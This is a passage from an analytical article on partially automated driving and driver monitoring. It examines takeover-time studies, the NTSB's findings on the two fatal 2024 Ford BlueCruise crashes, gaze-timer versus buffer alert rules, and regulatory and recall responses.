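If the car normally brakes gently for a stopped vehicle, at 3 metres per second squared, it has to start 150 metres away. A driver who sees it pass that point without slowing has 86 metres, or 2.9 seconds, before hard braking becomes unavoidable. If moving the foot and pressing the pedal takes one second, the driver has 1.9 seconds to decide that the car has failed. If the car normally brakes later and harder, at 4 metres per second squared, the driver has only 0.6 seconds to decide. So a car that brakes late gives its driver less time to recognise a silent failure, even if it nearly always stops safely. Carmakers could make failures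 easier to notice by having the car begin to slow early.

If the car ahead swerves and reveals a stopped vehicle 60 metres away, a driver at this speed can't stop in time, even by taking over and braking instantly, and has to steer around it.

### Silent steering failures in a simulator

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied silent failures by having participants supervise a simulated car as it drove round a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant steering error that made the car drift towards the edge of the road. Severe errors would have taken it off the road within a few seconds, while mild ones had little effect. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

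The researchers then calculated how much time was left before the car would have left the road. On average, it fitted a simple line:

time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available when the error began (in seconds)

If the error would have taken the car off the road in 2 seconds, the average driver took over after about 0.95 seconds, with 1.05 to spare. With 5 seconds available, the driver took over after about 2.9, with 2.1 to spare. Gentler failures were therefore safer, but drivers used nearly two-thirds of any extra time before taking over. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers may accumulate evidence of an error until they are convinced, which would take longer for a small error than a large one.

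In some trials, participants also had to count certain letters they heard. This task reduced the time left by about a tenth of a second and made their steering corrections about 12% weaker, a much smaller effect than the ordinary variation in drivers' responses. About 61% of the predicted variation was between trials by the same person and only 35% was between people, so even a driver with a good record would sometimes be slow.

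The drivers in Mole and colleagues' experiment left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But the car made an error in every trial, so the drivers knew to expect one, and they had nothing to look at except the road. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites an experiment in which the automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane. The two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of surprise, but they show that results depend heavily on the set-up. Mole and colleagues don't treat their drivers' success as reassuring. When they applied their model to plausible failures on the road, it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes.

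### Takeovers on real roads

Wang and Zhou collected road recordings and examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

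A falling time to collision doesn't prove that the driver reacted badly. For example, a driver closing at 10 metres per second on a car 40 metres ahead can brake at 2 metres per second squared and stop closing with 15 metres to spare. The time to collision still falls for the first 1.1 seconds, because the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. Wang and Zhou estimate that the conflict ended within five seconds in about three-quarters of cases.

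Some takeovers came much closer to a collision. Among the 323 cases of rapid closing, 40% had a time to collision below 2 seconds after the driver took over, and in 17% the car braked harder than 5 metres per second squared. Wang and Zhou chose these cases for signs of danger, so the percentages don't describe ordinary driving.

Wang and Zhou measured time from when the automation switched off, and nobody knows when each driver first saw the hazard, so their recordings can't give a takeover time comparable with those from simulators. But the recordings do suggest a practical improvement. After the automation switches off, a car could keep checking whether the driver is braking hard enough and add braking if necessary. Wang and Zhou recommend studying such support but did not test it.

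### Earlier requests, with sound and vibration

An earlier takeover request leaves the driver more time, although drivers also take longer to respond. Zhang and colleagues report figures from Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies. With 3 seconds of warning, drivers took over in 1.1 seconds on average, leaving 1.9 seconds. With 7 seconds of warning, they took 3.0 seconds, leaving 4.0, so about half of the extra time remained available. The figures come from different experiments, so the length of the warning may not explain all of the difference.

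A car travelling at 30 metres per second has to detect a problem 210 metres away to issue a takeover request 7 seconds ahead. Its sensor readings are less certain at that range, so earlier requests are likely to include more false ones, and drivers may come to ignore the requests. Zhang and colleagues think longer-range sensors, or warnings sent from one car to another, would help more than new kinds of alert.

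The form of the takeover request matters mainly if it is purely visual. In the few experiments that compared them directly, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound or a vibration than to a visual signal alone. A car at 67 mph travels 42 metres in that time. This delay makes it harder to defend Tesla's removal of the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert. Requests that also showed where the hazard was didn't shorten the average takeover time, although they might still help drivers choose the right response.

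Better takeover requests don't help when the car fails to detect a hazard, because it then issues no request. They can reduce the number of these silent failures only if the car first becomes better at detecting when it has reached its limits.

### Haptic cues and head-up displays

Some researchers have tried to keep drivers informed about the road all the time, so that they need less time to understand it when they take over. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) used haptic cues, which are patterns of vibration on the skin. Participants played the phone game Fruit Ninja in a simulated Level 4 car, and some of them received vibrations that signalled what was happening on the road. Those who received the cues answered more questions about the traffic correctly, played the game just as well, and didn't find the vibrations disruptive.

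Participants in Pandey's study also looked up at the road less often. That is a benefit in a Level 4 car, but it could be dangerous in a partially automated one, because a driver who relies on vibrations would get no cue about a pedestrian the system missed. Pandey tested what participants knew about the road but not whether they could take over faster.

*From Awareness to Intent* (2026) focuses on silent failures. It reports a simulator study of 48 people using augmented-reality head-up displays, which project information onto the driver's view of the road. The displays were meant to help drivers anticipate what was about to happen, and the analysis suggests that they improved takeovers by improving drivers' situation awareness.

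A display of this kind could alert the driver to a pedestrian the car hasn't detected, which a request can't do. If the display normally marks every pedestrian the car has detected, a missing mark is a sign that the car may not brake. But the driver has to notice that the mark is missing, which is harder than noticing a flashing light. The display also has to be accurate, because a mark on a pedestrian the car doesn't brake for would give the driver a reason to wait. A simulator study can't establish whether people would still check the marks after months with none missing.

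### Predicting whether a driver is ready

If a car could predict that its driver would need five seconds to take over, it could slow down or issue its request earlier. Many researchers try to estimate takeover time from the driver's eyes, heart rate, skin or brain activity. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured several of these signals in a simulator while drivers dealt with either a moving pedestrian or a stationary crash scene. The drivers either had no other task, held a conversation or did a memory task at the same time.

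The type of hazard made the most difference. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crash scene, while their manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more. This makes sense, because a pedestrian may stop, turn back or run, while a wreck stays where it is. The extra tasks had smaller effects on how drivers handled the car, and the bodily measures were less consistent. Neither task required drivers to look away from the road, so the results are only weak evidence about phone use.

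The result is a problem for any system that estimates readiness from the driver alone, because the same person might be ready for a stopped lorry but not for a child near the kerb. A car could combine its estimate of the driver with its sensor data about the road, but in a silent failure those data are wrong. If the sensors missed a hazard, the car would assess whether the driver was ready for an empty road.

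Wang and Zhou predicted takeovers using the traffic instead of the driver. They built a model of how people brake and compared it with what the car was doing. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than it would have been if it had braked like the model. Adding this comparison improved their predictions only slightly. Given one moment just before a takeover and one that wasn't, their prediction model ranked the right one higher 76.5% of the time, up from 75.6%. It predicts only whether a driver will intervene, so it can't identify a driver who should intervene but won't.

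### Haptic shared control

A more radical remedy is to keep the driver steering, so that there is less to take over. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation steer together, and the driver feels the automation's input as a force on the wheel. The usual alternative is traded control, in which the automation steers until the driver applies enough force to the wheel to take over.

George and colleagues compared the two in the simulator experiment in which the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist. With shared control, the 24 drivers reacted sooner, kept a longer minimum time to collision and needed less force at the wheel. The difference in reaction time was large, at about 1.3 standard deviations, but the difference in time to collision, which matters more for the motorcyclist's safety, was only about a third of a standard deviation.

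Part of the faster reaction may come from how the researchers measured it. With shared control, they recorded a reaction when the driver's force on the wheel opposed the automation's. A driver who is already holding the wheel firmly resists a sudden turn before deciding to. With traded control, they recorded a reaction only when the driver pushed hard enough for the automation to give way. But resisting a bad turn without thinking is also an advantage of shared control, and it would explain why the car stayed farther from the motorcyclist.

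The participants were aged 23 to 36, drove at a fixed 50 km/h and had no pedals. The researchers used simple versions of both systems and regard the results as preliminary. Some drivers said shared control made them feel more in control, but others disliked feeling the wheel push against them, and one felt less responsible when the system seemed to force a move.

Shared control requires the driver to help steer all the time. Merely requiring a hand on the wheel didn't prevent crashes on the Swedish test track. To adopt shared control, carmakers would have to give up hands-free driving, one of the main attractions of BlueCruise and Super Cruise. Shared control also covers only steering. If the car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane, the wheel may feel normal, and the driver still has to notice that the car isn't slowing.

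## What driver monitoring detects and what it misses

Shared control keeps the driver steering, but a car that allows hands-free driving needs another way to check that its driver is supervising. A driver monitoring system infers attention from signs that usually accompany it, such as a hand on the wheel or eyes pointed at the road, because no sensor measures attention directly.

### Sensors in the steering wheel

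The simplest method measures steering torque, the turning force on the wheel. People holding a wheel occasionally twist it slightly, so a long period without torque suggests that nobody is holding it. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the car shows a warning after 15 seconds without steering input and then issues more urgent alerts.

Torque is poor evidence even of whether the driver is holding the wheel. On a straight road, a relaxed hand may apply too little force to register, so a driver who is holding the wheel gets a warning anyway. A weight attached to the rim can apply enough force when nobody is holding it. Before the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the NTSB reports that the car detected torque for only 25 seconds of that time. The driver probably had his hands off the wheel for much of the trip, but the torque data can't show for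 how long.

Some carmakers use touch sensing instead. Electrodes in the rim measure a small electrical change when a hand comes close, so the car can detect a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it. This should prevent many unnecessary warnings, but a driver can rest one hand on the wheel and read a phone in the other. On the Swedish test track, people who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as people who didn't, so even perfect hand detection would have been little help in predicting who would brake.

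### From a picture of the face to an alert

A camera can check whether the driver is looking at the road. Most of these cameras use infrared lamps, which light the driver's face at night without dazzling them. Software finds the face in the image and estimates which way the head is facing from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. It then finds the pupils, and often the lamps' reflections on the eyes, to calculate the direction of gaze. It extends that direction as a straight line into a map of the cabin and records which zone the line meets.

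Ford's zones include the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the upper and lower parts of the centre console, the front side windows and the footwells. Only a gaze towards the windscreen counts as attentive. A driver who looks through a side window for a motorcycle therefore starts the same timer as one who looks at the navigation screen.

A driver who looks away from the windscreen for five seconds gets a chime and a visual warning. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, where the warning appears, the chime comes three seconds later. A driver who doesn't look up then gets a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car brakes, either to 10 km/h or to a complete stop. At 70 mph, the car travels 156 metres in the five seconds before the first alert.

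| Method | What it measures | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Turning force on the wheel | Where the driver is looking, and whether a light hand is on the wheel |
| Touch sensing | A hand on or near the rim | Where the driver is looking |
| Head position | Which way the face points | Whether the eyes have moved without the head |
| Gaze | Which way the eyes point | How far away the object is, and whether the driver takes it in |

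The last row leaves out a lot. In both of the fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024, the camera was working and the software classified the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

### The San Antonio crash

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston in his Mach-E, with BlueCruise holding about 75 mph on a motorway with a 70 mph limit. A Honda was stopped in his lane. He was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles.

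The driver had a better chance of avoiding the Honda than the late swerve of the car ahead might suggest. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The NTSB concluded that the car ahead was too far in front of him to have blocked his view of the Honda until the last moment.

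The Ford alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. Over the last five seconds, he looked mostly at the centre screen, with three glances at the road. Neither he nor the car braked or steered before hitting the Honda. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told police. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and the monitoring system had also classified him as attentive to the road, with medium to high confidence.

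The NTSB named the Ford driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed two contributing factors: the Ford's systems could not detect and respond to the stopped Honda, and the Honda's driver, who died, may have stopped there because he was drunk. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes intoxication. Police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking.

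### A timer that resets and a buffer that drains

The Ford gave no alert in the last five seconds because any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds set its timer back to zero. (Ford told investigators that a longer look is necessary in some cases, such as after an alert to a driver looking at the floor, but that these are unusual.)

A driver can notice some things in a 0.2-second look. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watching road scenes could spot an obvious hazard from less than half a second of video when half of the scenes contained one. In another, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57% of the hazards. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is much more like the hazards in the second study, because the driver doesn't expect it. The driver also has to see that the car isn't moving, which a quick glance can't reveal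 at a distance because the car's image grows too slowly.

Kircher and Ahlström's AttenD algorithm keeps a record of earlier glances. *Towards a Context-Dependent Multi-Buffer Driver Distraction Detection Algorithm* describes its central idea, a buffer that drains while the driver looks away and refills while the driver looks back. When the buffer is empty, the algorithm classifies the driver as distracted. The original buffer holds two seconds. If it drains and refills at the same rate, then over a short time Δ its level B changes as follows:

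- looking away: B becomes B − Δ, but never less than 0
- looking at the road: B becomes B + Δ, but never more than 2

Here are both methods applied to the glances that the Ford recorded before the San Antonio crash, starting with a full buffer:

| Seconds before impact | Driver looks at | Ford's timer at the end | Buffer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.0 s |
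| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 1.6 s | 0 (empty from 2.2 s before impact) |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 1.0 s | 0 (empty from 0.8 s before impact) |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 0.2 s |

The timer never gets a third of the way to its five-second limit, while the buffer runs out 2.2 seconds before impact. (The three looks at the road add up to one second. Another passage in the NTSB report gives their total as at most 0.4 seconds, which was probably meant to be the length of the longest one.)

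An alert 2.2 seconds before impact would have come when the Honda was 73 metres away. If the driver had taken one second to respond and then braked hard, at 8 metres per second squared, he would have hit it at about 49 mph instead of 75. If he had taken two seconds, he would hardly have slowed. In a simulator study of manual driving cited in the NTSB report, drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond.

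But the buffer was probably not full when the recording began. Three seconds earlier, the Ford had alerted the driver because he had looked away for at least five seconds, which would have emptied the buffer. To refill it, he would have had to watch the road for at least two of the next three seconds. With a half-full buffer, the alert would have come 4.0 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked hard one second later would have stopped about 30 metres short.

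A shorter limit on single glances would also have brought the earlier alert forward. Euro NCAP's limit is three seconds. If the Ford's last alert came after five seconds of looking away, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Alert during the last long look away | Alert in the final five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's five-second timer (as recorded) | 8 s before impact | None |
| Three-second limit | 10 s before impact | None |
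| Two-second buffer | 11 s before impact, or earlier | 2.2 s before impact, or earlier |

(If he was looking at the instrument cluster and the chime came after eight seconds, the other two rules would have alerted him three seconds earlier still.)

The alert 8 seconds before impact was early enough. The Honda was in view about 270 metres away, and the driver needed roughly 100 metres to respond and stop. He must have looked up, because the alert would otherwise have continued, but he soon looked back at the screen. An earlier alert might have had the same result. The buffer's main advantage in this case is that it would have alerted him again when he looked back at the screen, whereas Ford's timer reset after one look at the road.

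### How much looking away each rule allows

Euro NCAP also limits the total time spent looking away. A car with top marks must alert a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and only a look at the road lasting two seconds clears the count. The rules treat regular patterns of glances very differently:

| Repeated pattern | Share of time looking away | Five-second timer | Two-second buffer | 10 seconds in 30 |
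|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s away, 2 s back | 43% | Never alerts | Never alerts | Never alerts |
| 1 s away, 1 s back | 50% | Never alerts | Never alerts | Alerts after 19 s |
| 1.5 s away, 0.5 s back | 75% | Never alerts | Alerts after 3 s | Alerts after 13 s |
| 4 s away, 1 s back | 80% | Never alerts | Alerts after 2 s | Alerts after 12 s |

The buffer responds quickly to a driver who mostly looks away, but it never responds to one who looks away half the time in short glances. Whether that is too lenient depends on the road. In the simulator study, drivers whose glances inside the car lasted less than 1.1 seconds had no collisions, but they were driving by hand and would have known that the car would not brake for them.

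It is hard to tell whether the 10-second rule would have helped in San Antonio. The NTSB says the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. It gets this total by adding the looks away that triggered the two alerts to the final four seconds. But most of the first look away came before the last 30 seconds, so the total covers 34 to 37 seconds. If he watched the road for two seconds between the alerts, the count would have restarted and might not have reached 10 before he hit the Honda.

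Other algorithms use the same glance data differently. In a comparison published by NHTSA, one algorithm adds the length of the current glance to a running total of recent ones, and another uses the percentage of glances at the centre of the road. Any of these would be harder than Ford's timer to satisfy with a quick look up, but they all depend on the camera correctly identifying when the driver is looking at the road.

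### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. She had switched on hands-free BlueCruise 86 seconds earlier, at 78 mph. Two cars were stationary in her lane. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help.

Twenty-six seconds before impact, the Ford alerted the driver to look at the road, and within three seconds it recorded that she had. For the last five seconds, it recorded her gaze continuously on the windscreen and classified her as attentive with high confidence. Neither she nor the car braked or steered, and the Ford hit the second car at 72 mph.

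She had less time than the driver in San Antonio. The road curved, so the stopped cars could have been visible for about five seconds at most, and the car that swerved around them blocked her view for part of that time. At the speed limit, she could have had nearly eight seconds.

The monitoring camera saved one image, taken two seconds before impact. It shows the driver sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently on the wheel. Her left hand is holding a dark, straight-edged object that is mostly out of the picture and seems to be resting at the top of the wheel. The NTSB thinks it was probably her phone. Phone records show no call or message at that moment, but investigators couldn't examine the phone, so nobody knows whether she was using an app.

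She had also been drinking. Investigators used a hospital blood test taken several hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. They determined that the probable cause was this impairment, which cannabis may have made worse, together with her distraction and misuse of the automation. They listed her speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise keep closer to the speed limit as contributing factors.

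Alcohol alone might explain why a driver looking straight ahead didn't respond, so investigators can't tell from the crash how much the phone mattered. But the crash gave them a reason to test whether a driver could read a phone in that position without getting an alert.

### A phone in the line of sight

In November 2024, investigators put a man in a parked Mach-E and positioned him to match the saved image. He held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, first in one orientation and then the other, and looked at the phone and at markers around the windscreen. Ford connected a display that showed how the car classified each look.

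| Where he looked | How the car classified it |
|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Markers on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instruments (for one marker, alternating with windscreen when he held the phone horizontally) |
| The phone, held vertically | Windscreen |
| The phone, held horizontally | Windscreen |

Ford's software used only the direction of the driver's gaze, and the phone was in the same direction as the road. Poor eye tracking wasn't the problem, since the car classified nearly all the markers correctly. The camera also had a poor view of the phone. It sits on the steering column, pointing up at the driver's face, and captured only the phone's bottom edge.

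In principle, a camera could tell whether a driver is looking at a phone or the road by measuring the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight, because eyes turn inward to look at something close. For eyes 6.3 centimetres apart, the angle is about 7 degrees for a phone half a metre away and less than a tenth of a degree for a car 50 metres ahead. But Ford's gaze measurements can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. Errors that large in separate measurements of each eye could hide the difference in any one image, although averaging many images might reveal it. Mounting a camera higher, where it could see the phone itself, is probably easier.

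Measures that add up the time a driver spends looking away don't solve this problem, because time spent reading the phone would still count as looking at the road. AttenD's buffer would stay full, and Euro NCAP's 10-second count would stay at zero.

Euro NCAP expects a monitor to recognise phone use separately. According to the NTSB, this includes a phone held at the side of the steering wheel, between 9 and 11 o'clock or 1 and 3 o'clock. The phone in the Mach-E test was at the top of the wheel, roughly between those two regions, so a system might pass Euro NCAP's test and still miss a phone there.

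### Thought, drowsiness and alcohol

A driver who watches the road while thinking about an argument at work will satisfy any rule that only requires eyes on the road. Researchers have tried to detect this kind of distraction by measuring how concentrated a driver's gaze is. In one method, software calculates the share of a driver's gaze that falls within 10 degrees of the centre of the road. If the share drops below 58% over a minute, the driver gets a warning for looking away too much. If it rises above 92%, the software classifies the driver as lost in thought, because people who are thinking hard tend to stare ahead and check their mirrors less.

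This fits the Swedish experiment, in which unusually fixed staring was one of the warning signs that a driver would crash. It might also detect someone reading a phone held in the line of sight. But a conscientious driver on a straight, empty motorway has little reason to look elsewhere and might easily exceed 92% too. If carmakers rewarded drivers for keeping their eyes on the road and then alerted them for doing it too much, many owners would understandably think the system was broken.

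Ford designed the Mach-E's camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness. A separate feature monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it cannot work when BlueCruise is steering, which is when a sleepy driver gets the least stimulation. A camera can look for slow blinks and drooping eyelids even when the driver isn't steering, but the driver may already be dangerously tired by the time these signs become clear.

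Alcohol is even harder to detect because a drunk driver may still look at the road. The Philadelphia driver looked up within three seconds of her alert, which is all the system requires. But an alert only helps if the driver is fit to drive once they look up, and she was not. Detecting alcohol directly requires other equipment, such as sensors that test the driver's breath or skin. In 2021, the US Congress ordered the regulator to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. The regulator had still not issued the rule by March 2026, when the NTSB criticised the delay.

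### How accurately a camera measures gaze

The maximum error for Ford's system, 4.1 degrees, equals about 2.6 inches (6.6 centimetres) at the lower edge of the windscreen zone. Investigators kept their markers at least that far from the edge so that the error wouldn't affect their results. Drivers also look at points closer to the edge, so the system could count a look at the top of the dashboard as a look at the road.

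Small errors matter more when one look at the road resets the timer. Treat a five-second look at a screen as 25 observations of 0.2 seconds each, and suppose that the software wrongly classifies 2% of them as looks at the windscreen. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 25 are correct is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 60%

In four cases out of ten, an error would reset the timer and delay the alert even though the driver never looked up. Real errors tend to come in runs, such as when the driver turns their head, so the true effect is probably smaller. With AttenD, the same error would add only 0.2 seconds to the buffer.

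The test in the parked Mach-E involved one man, so it doesn't show how often the system fails for other people or in difficult light. Infrared lamps mostly solve the problem of darkness. Sunglasses are less predictable because some dark lenses block infrared light. Low sun can wash out the image because sunlight contains a lot of infrared, and thick frames or drooping eyelids can hide the pupils. Software trained mostly on a narrow range of faces may also do worse on others.

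Average accuracy can hide these differences between drivers. If a system works almost perfectly for 95 drivers in 100 and hardly at all for the other five, its average will look good, but those five will drive every day with no useful monitoring or with constant false alerts. Buyers would need to see results for people like them, wearing the kind of glasses they wear.

The image from San Antonio shows how hard it can be to check a single measurement afterwards. The driver was wearing glasses, and his left eye appears closed and his right eye only partly open. The camera may have caught him blinking or looking down, but the image gives some reason to question how well the system could track his eyes, even though it reported medium to high confidence that he was attentive.

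When the camera cannot detect the driver's eyes, designers face the same trade-off as with a doubtful radar echo. The car can alert a driver who may be watching the road, or stay silent and perhaps miss one who is reading a message.

### The cost of false alerts

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alerts, because drivers are attentive most of the time. Suppose a system assesses the driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. It detects 95% of dangerous distraction and wrongly alerts an attentive driver 2% of the time. (These figures are invented.)

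| Share of time dangerously distracted | Correct alerts per hour | False alerts per hour | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 | 6 | 16% |
| 1% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 7.2 | 95% |

The most careful drivers therefore get the least reliable alerts. They have good reason to be irritated, and some will ignore the system or turn the automation off. False alerts also become more dangerous as they escalate, because a car that needlessly slows to 10 km/h on a motorway is the kind of obstacle the two Fords hit.

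Shorter limits on how long a driver can look away catch more distraction but also flag more legitimate glances. Before changing lanes, a driver may check a mirror, look over their shoulder and check the mirror again. A system that counts drivers as attentive only when they look through the windscreen would treat the whole check as distraction. This rarely matters with a five-second limit, but a two-second limit could trigger alerts when drivers look for motorcycles, a habit the system should not discourage.

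AttenD reduces this problem by treating looks at the mirrors and speedometer as necessary for driving, unlike looks at a phone or a screen. A later version, AttenD2.0, has several buffers and takes the situation into account, so it can in principle require a look to the side at a junction and penalise one on a motorway. *Exploratory Development of Algorithms for Determining Driver Attention Status* tested four buffer-based algorithms on video of 24 drivers, and the best used the car's speed as well as where the driver was looking. This makes sense because a car travels 67 metres during a two-second glance at 75 mph but only 18 metres at 20 mph.

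Ford's timer reset after a driver looked at the road for only 0.2 seconds. Ford may have chosen this partly to avoid false alerts, although its published explanations concern false braking, not monitoring. Avoiding false alerts is a weak reason for such a short threshold, because requiring a longer look would rarely trouble attentive drivers, who spend most of the time looking at the road anyway. Ford's owner's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times and calls BlueCruise an aid. The NTSB regards Ford's use of both gaze and steering torque as an improvement on torque alone.

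## Whether stricter safeguards keep drivers engaged

Ford's monitor classified both drivers in the fatal BlueCruise crashes as attentive. One apparent remedy is a stricter rule, which could alert drivers sooner, require a longer look at the road before the timer resets, or slow the car when the driver doesn't respond. It is much harder to tell whether drivers then supervise better or only get better at satisfying the rule than it is to tighten the rule.

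### What the rules and ratings require

UN Regulation 171 is binding in Europe for newer Level 2 systems. The regulation makes camera monitoring compulsory, with alerts that become more insistent, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne*. Euro NCAP and IIHS only publish ratings, so a carmaker can still sell a car that scores badly.

| Rule or rating | First alert for looking away | Distance covered by then at 70 mph | What follows if the driver doesn't respond |
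|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | 5 s | 156 m | Stronger alerts, then a controlled stop |
| Euro NCAP (top marks) | 3 s in one look, or 10 s in total within 30 s | 94 m for one long look | Further warnings and intervention by the car |
| IIHS (good rating) | 10 s, with two kinds of signal | 313 m | A third kind of signal or slowing by 20 s, an emergency procedure by 35 s |
| US federal standards | None | – | None |

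The IIHS limits look lenient compared with the others, but its rating also covers more than alert timing. To do well, a system has to monitor both the driver's eyes and hands, involve the driver in lane changes, and not run with the seat belt unfastened or emergency braking switched off. IIHS published its first safeguard ratings, for 14 systems, in March 2024. It rated none good, Lexus's Teammate acceptable, two systems marginal and 11 poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

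European law is stricter about distraction when drivers steer by hand than when they supervise automation. Since July 2026, every new car in the EU has needed a distraction warning that sounds after the driver looks away for 3.5 seconds at motorway speed, while Regulation 171 allows a supervising driver five seconds. The extra time makes sense while the automation is working, because the car stays in its lane, but not when the automation fails silently, because nobody is then watching for the hazard.

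American carmakers certify their own cars against federal standards, and no such standard covers driver monitoring. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to help develop one and then make it compulsory. In its report on the two Ford crashes, the NTSB said there was still an "urgent need" for US requirements and that Euro NCAP and IIHS already had stricter tests.

### What drivers learn from the alerts

The IIHS and MIT study that Homendy summarised for the NTSB followed 14 volunteers who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for about a month. They drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention reminders, roughly one every three miles. The car measured attention by steering torque, and about half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough to register.

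Over the weeks, drivers let fewer reminders escalate to the next stage. But they also looked away more, did more things unrelated to driving and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. The longer they had used the system, the sooner they let go of the wheel again after a reminder ended. They had apparently learned to treat the first reminder as a prompt to nudge the wheel.

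The alerts changed drivers' behavior quite strongly without making them attentive. However, the study covered one small group using a torque sensor, which is unusually easy to satisfy. A camera is harder to satisfy because the driver at least has to look up, but Ford's timer reset after a look of 0.2 seconds, which takes about as little effort as nudging the wheel. The study also didn't include drivers who got no reminders, and they might well have done worse.

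If drivers learn whatever stops the alert, designers should make watching the road properly the easiest way to stop it. Requiring a two-second look at the road and counting earlier looks away both help. A lockout, which disables the automation for a while after a driver ignores several alerts, goes further by giving drivers a reason to avoid the first alert. But a driver who is locked out still has to finish the trip, and may be just as distracted while steering by hand.

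Even a monitor that nobody could cheat would solve only part of the problem. Call the share of time drivers spend looking away a, and the share of hazards they fail to act on while looking at them m. If a driver who is looking away always misses the hazard, then

P(driver misses) = a + (1 − a) × m

Tesla owners in Morando's study looked away from the road 36% of the time with Autopilot on, and 28% of the drivers on the Swedish test track hit an object they were looking at. If drivers miss every hazard while looking away and 28% of hazards while looking at them, they would miss 54% overall. Halving the time spent looking away would cut this to 41%, and eliminating it would leave 28%.

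This estimate is rough because the numbers come from different cars and situations, and the formula overstates the risk for drivers who choose safe moments to look away. Keeping drivers' eyes on the road could prevent many misses, perhaps nearly half, but it would not help a driver who sees the stopped car and waits for the automation to brake.

### Tesla's recall of two million cars

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars in the US because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse (recall 23V-838). The recall covered nearly all the cars Tesla had sold there with Autopilot's steering function. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which a Tesla drove into something ahead although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or at least slow down.

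Tesla fixed this with a software update but did not concede that NHTSA's analysis was right. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, made the system easier to engage, and added checks on the driver when the car was off the motorway. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to the system.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in April 2024, and soon told Tesla that it had identified 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. These crashes can't show that the recall failed, though critics of Tesla often cite them as proof. Twenty crashes could be a big improvement or none at all, depending on how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot and how often they had crashed before the update.

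NHTSA's other objection, that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and was easy to reverse, was better founded. Drivers who find attention checks most annoying are likely to be the ones who trigger them most, so the drivers an optional safeguard is meant for will tend to decline it or turn it off.

Tesla changed the checks again in 2024, when it began letting American drivers using Full Self-Driving keep their hands off the wheel while the cabin camera watches them. UA.News, relaying Electrek, reports that Tesla has recently relaxed the reminders too. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes a congressman's request that NHTSA establish whether the monitoring works. Forty-three cases among more than a million users are not enough to show how common sleeping at the wheel is. They are still awkward for Tesla, because closed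 eyes should be one of the easier things for a camera to detect.

### The NTSB's recommendations

On 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) wrote to the US transport department, NHTSA and Ford with what it wanted changed after the BlueCruise crashes:

| Subject | What the NTSB asked for | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Alerts for short looks away that add up over a prolonged period; a monitor that can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it; alerts timed to keep eyes-off-road time short | NHTSA, for all new Level 2 cars; Ford, for its new cars |
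| Emergency braking | BlueCruise to run only with it engaged | Ford |
| Speed | A tighter limit on how far cruise control may exceed the posted speed | Ford |
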